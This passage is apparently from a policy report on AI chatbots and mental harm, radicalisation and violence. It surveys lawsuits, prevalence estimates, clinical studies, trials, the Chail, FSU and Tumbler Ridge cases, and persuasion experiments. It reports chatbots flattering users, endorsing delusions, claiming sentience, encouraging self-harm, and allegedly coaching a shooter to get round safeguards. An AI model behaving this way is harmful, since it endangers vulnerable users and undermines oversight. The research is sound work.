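Litigation can also force companies to hand over internal records that they would never put in a safety framework. Much of the evidence behind Florida's safety claims against Altman came out at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against him, which concerned a different dispute. That evidence included the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and testimony by Tasha McCauley, a former board member, about a "toxic culture of lying".

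Courts can act quickly when the danger is specific. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Within days a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. But she knew who might harm her and which product he was using, while most potential victims of a chatbot user know neither.

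### Harms that courts reach late or not at all

Most lawsuits start only after someone has died, and they move slowly compared with AI development. Sewell Setzer died in February 2024, and his mother's case settled without a trial almost two years later, after companies had released several more generations of models. The threat of a lawsuit can still deter companies, but the deterrent is weak while courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product or whether its output is protected speech. Settlements prolong that uncertainty because a company can avoid a damaging precedent by paying the families with the strongest evidence, then keep contesting the weaker cases.

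The deterrent is weakest for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $500 billion released a model that helped someone kill a million people, and courts valued each life at $10 million. The damages would be $10 trillion, and the company could pay at most 5% of them before going bankrupt, so it would have a financial reason to guard against only a small part of the harm. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, but it would be a new legal duty, and insurers can't pay unlimited damages either.

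Courts struggle with radicalisation for a different reason. Someone radicalised by a chatbot probably won't sue the company that made it, and their neighbours can't normally sue over a belief. A plaintiff with a clear injury appears only if there is an attack, and then has to show that the company is liable despite the attacker's own decision to commit it. Dependence spread thinly over millions of users poses a similar problem, because none of them has lost enough to justify the cost of a lawsuit.

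Attorneys general can fill part of this gap because they can sue on behalf of the public even when no one person has been badly injured. They must still show that the company broke a law. Criminal law readily covers the attacker, but to convict the developer, a prosecutor would usually have to prove that the company had a guilty state of mind. In September 2026, while suing OpenAI under existing Florida law, Uthmeier called for legislation to impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity.

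## Evidence on chatbots and psychological destabilisation

A court hearing a lawsuit over a suicide has to decide what caused one death, but legislators need to know how common such crises are among chatbot users and how many would not have happened without the chatbot. Researchers have rough estimates of how common the crises are, but very little evidence on how many are caused by chatbots.

### How many users show signs of crisis

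The most widely cited figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, a post published on 27 October 2025, which estimated the share of ChatGPT's users who showed certain signs in a given week. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had claimed 800 million weekly users earlier that month. The table uses his figure to convert these shares into numbers of people.

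| Sign in the conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some users showed more than one of these signs, so adding up the rows would count them twice.

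To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and searched ChatGPT traffic for matches. The signs are so rare that even a very accurate detector will flag many people who are well, and OpenAI accepted some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. Suppose 500 in every million users are in a psychotic or manic crisis. A detector that caught 400 of them and wrongly flagged 0.03% of everyone else, about 300 people, would produce the published rate of 0.07%, but more than 40% of its flags would be false alarms. The post gives no error rates for the detector, so outsiders can't correct for this. OpenAI also warns that the estimates "may change materially" as the methods improve.

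A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, to about 29 million, if they were different people each week. The post doesn't indicate where in that range the total falls. The figures also include people who would have been ill without ChatGPT.

Hospital records provide an independent check, though they measure something different. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched for mentions of AI in the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They then read the matching notes of patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. They judged that chatbot use had made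 the psychosis worse in 28 cases, or about one in 7,700 of the 215,712 patients.

This rate is not comparable with OpenAI's estimates, although Bergson and colleagues write that it "converges" with them. It is a share of patients over more than three years, whereas OpenAI's closest figure, 0.01%, is the share of messages that showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

A similar search in Denmark covered nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that it found mostly worsened delusions, but also possible worsening of mania, suicidal thinking and eating disorders. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of affected patients at 38, or about 0.07%, which is five times the Vanderbilt rate. The Danish researchers counted more kinds of harm, which may explain part of the difference.

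Both searches probably missed many cases, because they could find a case only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, told NR Times, in *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*, that he was seeing only "the tip of the iceberg". He also said that such notes probably became more common partly because staff became more aware of chatbots. Both rates are shares of all patients, including those who never used a chatbot, so neither measures the risk to chatbot users.

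### How conversations could reinforce a delusion

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a mechanism that they call provisional. It combines intensive chatbot use by an already vulnerable user with two faults in the chatbot: sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter the user, and hallucination, the invention of false facts.

A man who lives alone and sleeps badly might begin to suspect that his neighbours are watching him. A friend might tell him this was unlikely, or ask whether he was all right. A chatbot might treat the suspicion as reasonable and supply details that seem to support it. He might then return the next night with new observations. Because a chatbot composes each reply from the conversation so far, his suspicion would gradually become the starting point for everything it writes. He might also tire of friends who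 doubt him and see less of them, so fewer people would contradict him and the chatbot would make up more of his company. The same process could reinforce a depressed user's belief that nothing will ever improve.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) sets out a formal model of this process. Ideal Bayesians are users who weigh evidence perfectly, and a simple calculation shows how even they could be misled. Suppose the man gives his suspicion a 10% chance of being true, and believes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one. His odds start at 1 to 9, and each agreement doubles them. After five agreements they are 32 to 9, a probability of 78%, and after ten he is more than 99% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed with him whether or not he was right, its replies gave him no evidence, and he should still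 put the chance at 10%.

Moore and colleagues provide the best evidence on how real conversations develop. They collected messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them members of a support group. The flattery figure that Ifländer and colleagues cite comes from these messages. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. These percentages are approximate because a language model labelled the messages, and it agreed with the majority of human raters on about 78% of a test sample.

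After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average as they did after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in the chatbot may be more likely to become romantic. Moore and colleagues also found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

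These logs fit the proposed mechanism well, but they include no comparison group of users who stayed well. Most come from an older model, although *DelusionEval* (2026), a set of tests built from similar transcripts, found the same kinds of behaviour in newer chatbots.

### Cases seen by doctors

In most cases doctors have described, the patient had other reasons to become ill. Bergson and colleagues sorted the 28 Vanderbilt patients by the role the chatbot appeared to play. It had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and become the subject of the delusion in six. It seemed to have brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

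Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 patients with psychosis who had used AI only for ordinary purposes, such as finding recipes. This suggests that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness, but it could also mean that doctors ask more about a patient's recent habits when the psychosis is new. A first psychotic episode is also not necessarily a first mental health problem, since 25 of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication at some point.

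The case report *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. Six weeks after he started an antipsychotic, he had improved only a little. His parents reported that he was becoming more secretive and spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. This resembles the withdrawal in the proposed mechanism, but his delusions came first, and social withdrawal was among the symptoms that had brought him to the clinic.

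*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with hallucinations and delusions of grandeur. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages from the previous three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a fever and had recently stopped sleeping altogether, so physical illness was another possible cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had a manic episode brought on by a substance. The chatbot was not the primary cause of his illness, but it supported his delusions and contradicted his doctors' advice, which could have made him harder to treat.

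Larger collections of cases have the same weakness. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reviewed 35 reported instances in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened around the time of chatbot use. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals by late 2025, and press reports had linked at least 14 deaths to serious spirals. These cases are good evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but they were all collected because a chatbot was involved, so they can't show whether delusions have become more common.

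### Trials on loneliness and dependence

A randomised trial can separate cause from effect because chance decides who gets which treatment. The chatbot trials so far have measured milder outcomes than psychosis or suicide, mainly loneliness, wellbeing and attachment.

Few studies have compared using a chatbot with not using one. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that a prominent 2025 trial had no group that abstained. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since come closer in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paying ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks while a control group gave them up for one day. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had the control group play word games instead of using a chatbot.

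Two other trials varied the chatbot's behaviour. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) altered a model's internal activity to make it more or less likely to seek a relationship with the user. The table gives differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people vary, unless otherwise stated.

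| Trial | Participants and length | Effects | No significant effect on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: abstaining for 14 days or one day | 625 American ChatGPT users, two weeks | Abstainers less lonely (−0.10 SD), with more in-person contact (+0.18 SD) | Emotional state, general wellbeing |
| Guingrich and Graziano: companion chatbot or word games | At least ten minutes a day for three weeks | Chatbot users wanted more social contact after one and two weeks | Loneliness, social health |
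| Ibrahim and colleagues: sycophantic or neutral chatbot | 1,364 Americans across all groups, three weeks | Less satisfaction with real-world contact (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, or 0.20 SD) | Time spent with other people |
| Kirk and colleagues: relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding chatbot | 2,028 British adults, four weeks | More distress at parting (+6 points out of 100) and more desire for AI companionship (+5.8) | Emotional health, social health |

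The effect Zhao and colleagues found is small. A fall of 0.10 SD in loneliness would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Two weeks after the trial, the difference had grown to 0.16 SD. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help. So a chatbot may reduce human contact even among people who don't use it as a companion.

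The loneliness result calls for caution. The participants were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and they knew which group they were in, which may have affected how they rated their own loneliness. About 86% of the abstainers completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the control group. In the two weeks after the trial, ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference in use between the groups, even though the difference in loneliness persisted. If the effect is real, it may have lasted because people kept up the habit of talking to each other, rather than because they were still using AI less.

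The evidence on whether chatbots make people withdraw from others is mixed. In one trial, people who gave up AI saw more of others. In another, people with a sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with others as those with a neutral one, but enjoyed it slightly less. These results are compatible, because only the first trial compared using AI with giving it up. Neither trial showed the kind of isolation that doctors describe in their patients. In a separate experiment with 500 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that 54.6% preferred a sycophantic chatbot to neutral and challenging ones, so a company that made its chatbot less agreeable might lose some users.

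To study dependence, Kirk and colleagues looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern seen in addiction research. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, it was about one more person for every 11. These people didn't have a diagnosed disorder, and the trial didn't follow them long enough to see what happened next. The trial's chatbot was several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models, which supports the argument that a compute threshold is a poor test for this kind of harm.

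Some studies find benefits. In a randomised trial that Moore and colleagues cite, adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly more than people on a waiting list after using a chatbot built for therapy. This comparison does not show whether the chatbot was as good as a therapist. It is also weak evidence about general-purpose chatbots, which are not designed as treatment.

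The same person can benefit from a chatbot and become dependent on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes earlier research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", companion chatbot users who were less lonely than others but had more signs of problematic use. A law that measured only loneliness or only dependence would miss either the harm or the benefit to these users.

Even the largest of these trials is far too small to detect an effect on psychosis. At OpenAI's weekly rate, only one or two of the 2,028 people in the British trial would have shown signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The trials therefore do not show whether chatbots cause rare but severe crises.

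### Why causation is still open

Psychosis long predates chatbots, and people's delusions have often featured the technology of their time. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* traces such delusions back more than a century and notes a later rise in delusions about the internet. As chatbot use grows, more people will have used one shortly before becoming psychotic, even if chatbots have no effect on the illness.

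Distressed people also seek out chatbots. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, surveys in several countries suggest that between a quarter and a half of respondents use them for mental health. Illness can also increase use directly, since someone with mania who sleeps two hours a night has many more hours to talk to a chatbot.

These problems are serious enough that *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the psychiatric literature, concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. That conclusion is fair, but it is not evidence that chatbots are safe. The mechanism is plausible, chatbots endorse delusions in the logs, and doctors in two countries have independently recorded patients who seem to have got worse. This is enough evidence to justify making companies look for the harm, but not enough to estimate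 how many deaths chatbots have caused.

Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases in which a user showed worrying behaviour but no harm was reported. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time and include their chat logs, which could show whether the delusion or the heavy chatbot use came first. Knowing the order wouldn't establish that one caused the other, because the early stages of an illness might cause both.

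The study most likely to settle the question is a very large version of the company-run experiment suggested earlier, linked to medical records and analysed by outsiders. The company would randomly assign consenting users either the ordinary chatbot or a version trained to challenge delusional or hopeless beliefs. Nobody would get a chatbot more dangerous than the one already on sale. Researchers would compare the two groups' diagnoses of psychosis, hospital admissions and suicide attempts over a year. They would need medical records because users might stop mentioning their delusions to a chatbot that disagreed with them, even if they were just as ill, and a detector that reads conversations could then wrongly indicate improvement.

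Suppose that 30 in every 100,000 users of the safer version had a first psychotic episode during the year, and that the ordinary version raised this by a fifth, to 36. A trial would need about 1.4 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would be enormous for a medical trial, but less than 0.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025. If a trial of that size found no difference, a large effect would be unlikely.

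The trial would measure the harm done by one chatbot design. Measuring the effect of having a chatbot at all would require a third group that gave it up, as in Zhao and colleagues, and keeping a million people away from chatbots for a year would be hard. Neither the companies nor the hospitals could currently run even the simpler trial alone, because the companies hold the conversations and the hospitals hold the diagnoses.

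## Evidence on chatbots, radicalisation and violence

Researchers know even less about whether chatbots radicalise people than about whether they cause psychosis. OpenAI's weekly estimates covered psychosis, suicide and attachment but not support for violence, and people who come to support violence rarely see a doctor about it. The evidence comes mainly from a few attacks by people who had talked to chatbots, and from experiments that tested whether AI models could change people's minds about much milder subjects.

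### Four links between a chatbot and an attack

Public debate tends to run together four different things:

- A chatbot changes a person's beliefs, so that someone who rejected violence comes to support it.
- A chatbot encourages someone who already intends to commit violence.
- A chatbot gives practical help with an attack.
- A company learns that a user may be dangerous and fails to warn the authorities.

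Only the first of these is radicalisation, and only if the new belief is that violence for some cause is acceptable. A chatbot that persuades a user that the moon landings were faked has not radicalised them. Encouragement can be a borderline case, because a person may support violence in principle for years before deciding to commit any. Encouraging someone who already has a plan does not radicalise them, though it may still affect whether anyone dies.

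The distinction matters because each problem has a different remedy. A developer can train a model to refuse practical help whatever the user's politics. Preventing changes of belief raises the free speech problem described earlier. A duty to warn requires someone to monitor private conversations.

### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the Replika app, according to BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

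Gizmodo reported prosecutors' claim that Chail hadn't decided to act until he shared his thoughts with Sarai. That is hard to reconcile with the chronology in the judge's sentencing remarks (Hilliard, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, 2023). Chail conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar. He applied for military and police jobs partly to get closer to the royal family, and he bought the crossbow on 9 November. He joined Replika on 2 December, so the chatbot can't have given him the idea.

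Sarai did encourage him. When he asked whether he was mad or delusional, it said he wasn't, and when he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him. The psychiatrists in the case disagreed about whether he was psychotic. But the prosecution's expert thought the chatbot's supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions, and a doctor who treated him thought loneliness and depression had made him especially vulnerable to its encouragement.

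On 11 December the chatbot also told Chail that his purpose was to live. He told the police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised he was not a killer and gave himself up. Hilliard accepted that this was why he abandoned the plan.

The case also involved psychological destabilisation. Hilliard found that by Christmas Day Chail had lost touch with reality and believed he would be united with Sarai after death. He also found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill. Hilliard sentenced him to nine years' custody, starting in a high-security psychiatric hospital. A frontier law with today's threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered Sarai, since no developer in 2021 had trained a model with close to that many.

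### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, faces murder charges and has pleaded not guilty. WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) reports five wounded, while Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) reports six.

Prosecutors released more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, dating back to March 2024. He wrote about loneliness, suicide and extremist violence, and repeatedly mentioned Timothy McVeigh, the Oklahoma City bomber. ChatGPT responded to his despair with sympathy and suggested crisis hotlines, but Mother Jones found little sign in his later messages that this had helped. Over nearly three hours on the morning of the attack, he asked eight questions about firearms and eleven about mass shootings,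 and ChatGPT answered all of them in detail.

Those answers are the clearest evidence of practical help in any of the three cases. OpenAI's spokesman, quoted in The Western Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026), said that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available on the internet and had not encouraged illegal activity. If he is right, the answers may have added little to what Ikner could have found with a search engine.

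The better criticism is that the chatbot did not assess the user's messages together. Many people ask about guns or notorious crimes, but far fewer have also told the same chatbot for a year that they are suicidal. A system that considered the whole history might have detected a danger that was not apparent from any single question, though it would also have flagged troubled people who were never going to hurt anyone.

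A lawsuit by a victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped convince Ikner that change can require violence. That would be radicalisation, but the chat history alone can't establish that it happened. His suicidal messages began in March 2024, when the released history starts, so his despair does not seem to have developed over months of conversation. The history also can't show what he believed before then, or what he read and heard elsewhere.

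OpenAI says it identified the account after learning of the attack and then told the police, so there is no known decision by its staff to withhold information about Ikner.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI before the state brought its civil suit. He said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". The frontier laws include a similar comparison in their list of routes to catastrophe, but this shooting was far below their casualty threshold, and the model was not acting autonomously because the user prompted every answer.

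### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June.

An automated system flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's descriptions of gun violence in ChatGPT, and about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police, according to anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (relayed in Castanet, *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*). OpenAI confirmed that it considered telling the police but decided the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It also said that excessive enforcement can distress young people and their families, for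 example if officers arrive unannounced (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*, 2026).

She got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had named her, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. The company promised Canada's AI minister that it would improve its detection of banned users, strengthen its rules on contacting the police and set up a direct point of contact with Canadian officers.

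An earlier warning might not have prevented the attack. The police already knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health problems, and had removed guns from her home and later returned them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*. A report from OpenAI could have prompted them to look at the household again, or told them little new. Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies violence prevention at the University of Ottawa, called OpenAI's decision "a missed opportunity". Cynthia Khoo, a human rights lawyer, warned against turning AI companies into "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement".

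Both concerns are reasonable, and any reporting rule has to trade one against the other. Suppose a company finds 10,000 accounts a year with disturbing violent conversations, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. Reporting all of them would send the police to 9,990 people who would not have attacked anyone. If the company reported only the 200 most specific threats, and these included four of the ten attackers, it would send the police to only 196 such people but miss six attackers.

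A Mother Jones article made more serious allegations in September 2026. It claimed that ChatGPT had vividly described classroom violence and advised Van Rootselaar on bypassing its safeguards. The article does not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). The federal government said the article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026).

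In November, *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quoted the chatbot as advising, "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it." Later that month, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) relayed a further allegation of practical help in the months before the shooting. If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI's failure went well beyond not calling the police. But they concern violent fantasies and weapons, and do not show that ChatGPT won the shooter over to a cause.

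### What the cases can and can't show

| | Chail | Florida State University | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the attacker's beliefs about violence | No, the plan came first | Alleged in a lawsuit | Not shown |
| Encouraged an existing intention | Yes, but also discouraged it | Alleged in a lawsuit; OpenAI denies it | Alleged in the press |
| Gave practical help | Not a significant part of the judge's findings | Yes, though OpenAI says the information was public | Alleged in the press |
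| Company had concerns and did not warn the police | Not shown | Not shown; OpenAI says it found the account afterwards | Yes |

None of the three cases establishes that a chatbot radicalised anyone. Mother Jones reports that since 2025 people in Canada, Finland and several parts of the United States have allegedly used AI chatbots to prepare for violence. This does not establish radicalisation by a chatbot either, because people prepare for violence after they have formed the intention to commit it.

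There are only a handful of these cases, and they have the same weakness as the collections of psychosis cases: some attackers will have used a chatbot simply because many people do. Journalists and investigators also looked at the chat histories because of an attack or a suspected plot, so they would miss anyone a chatbot talked out of violence before the police became involved.

The cases therefore support rules on practical help and warnings more strongly than rules on belief. But current frontier laws contain no duty to warn the police about a dangerous user.

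### How persuasive AI models are

Experiments can measure changes in belief much more precisely than criminal cases can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with human persuaders. In its four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, AI and human persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people in nearly 19,000 conversations.

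In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Each was then randomly assigned to one of three text conversations: with an AI model that tried to persuade them, with a human who tried to persuade them, or with an AI model about a neutral topic. They weren't told whether they were talking to an AI model or a human. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Participants then rated the proposal again.

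The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for everyone except the randomly chosen members of the public. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics and were paid to research them. Some later returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

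| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The shifts are relative to the neutral chat. The last row compares the coached debaters with AI models in the same experiment, while the other rows use results pooled across experiments.

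The AI models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

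The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI model increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was the effect on donations in the fourth experiment. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, but the study doesn't show what happens when someone talks to a chatbot every day.

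### Conspiracy theories

The same persuasive ability can make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that short conversations with an AI model durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The finding suggested that chatbots might counter one influence that can draw people towards extremism.

Later experiments have repeated the result. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans who held conspiratorial beliefs about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They ran each experiment within eleven days of the attack, when few facts were available. A conversation with an AI model reduced belief by about 7 points out of 100 in each experiment, compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic.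 The evidence was mixed on whether talking to the AI model also made people less receptive to later conspiracy theories.

The Kirk experiment also measured support for political violence and found no effect. Support was already very low in every group, so it could not have fallen much. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence on whether a chatbot could change the mind of someone who supports violence.

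A model can also promote conspiracy theories if someone instructs it to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had similar effects.

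When told to use only accurate arguments, the model was less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, raising belief by 4.6 points, but about as effective at debunking them. A follow-up conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting point. Developers' choices also mattered. In the last experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied.

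Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked on all three of these studies, so replication by an unconnected team would be stronger evidence.

### From a trial to real life

The trials show that AI models can change political attitudes, but they do not establish that chatbots radicalise people. The most basic reason is that no trial tried to make participants support violence, which would have been unethical. Moving someone from 50 to 63 on a policy question is very different from persuading them that killing is justified. People hold their views on violence more firmly than their views on most policies, and friends and family usually share them.

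Researchers also told the models in the trials to persuade. An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction, and its tendency to agree with the user makes it more likely to reinforce an existing grievance than to argue for a new cause. The trials are more relevant to a chatbot that someone might build to recruit for an extremist group, but the recruiter would still have to get people to use it, whereas the trial participants were paid.

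Changing an attitude may not change behaviour either. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to support real petitions. The conversations increased the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the models and methods that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mainly among people who had not already supported the cause, while behaviour changed mainly among those who had.

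That last result is the closest experimental parallel to the case of Chail, who had a plan before he started using a chatbot. It suggests that chatbots may be better at moving sympathisers to act than at converting opponents. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries almost no risk, so the result may not extend to murder.

Like psychosis, radicalisation to the point of violence is too rare for trials of this size to detect or rule out. If chatbots led one user in a million to plan an attack, a trial with 7,000 participants would have less than a 1% chance of including one such person. Months of conversation might also affect an isolated and angry person in ways that 14 minutes would not affect a paid volunteer.

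A better study would compare the chat histories of people convicted of terrorism offences with those of similar users who had committed no crime. Researchers would need dated evidence of when each offender came to support violence, to tell whether the belief or the chatbot use came first. Courts sometimes have that evidence, as in Chail's case, where job applications, a purchase record and the date he joined an app showed that the plan came first.

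## Whether societal harms can be tested for before release

Frontier AI laws rely on developers to test a model against thresholds for dangerous capabilities before release, so evidence from court records and chat logs comes too late. Anyone who wants to extend this process to manipulation, dependence and the reinforcement of delusions has to show that developers can measure them before release.

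### Capability tests and interaction tests

A capability test measures whether a model can complete a dangerous task. An interaction test measures how a model treats the people it talks to and, ideally, how that treatment affects them. The table shows one invented example of each.

| Step | Capability test for hacking | Interaction test for delusions |
|---|---|---|
| Define the target | Breaking into a copy of a company's network | Reinforcing a user's delusions |
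| Set up the test | Give the model a hacker's tools and switch off its safeguards | Have simulated users or volunteers talk to the model as customers would |
| Run it | Let the model attack many networks | Hold many long conversations |
| Choose a baseline | What a hacker can do without the model | What an older model or a trained person would have replied |
| Score it | Check whether the model got in | Have clinicians, or a model applying their criteria, judge the replies |
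| Estimate the harm | Judge who would use this ability and what damage they could do | Judge how real users would react |

Hacking tests are much easier to score than flattery tests, because the model either gets in or doesn't, and a single success proves that it can. Nearly every model can flatter someone, so one flattering reply proves very little, and a threshold has to depend on how often the model flatters users without being asked. The tester therefore needs to run many conversations and decide what rate of flattery is too high.

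The other difficulty is that some harms take time to appear. Ifländer and colleagues distinguish between harm from a single reply, harm that builds up over many messages, and harm that appears only after prolonged use. A tester can check one reply for encouragement of suicide, and can simulate a long conversation in which a delusion grows. But a simulated user has no friends to withdraw from, so simulation can't show whether a real person would become dependent. At most it can show whether the model does things that seem likely to cause dependence, such as discouraging the user from seeing other people.

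### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

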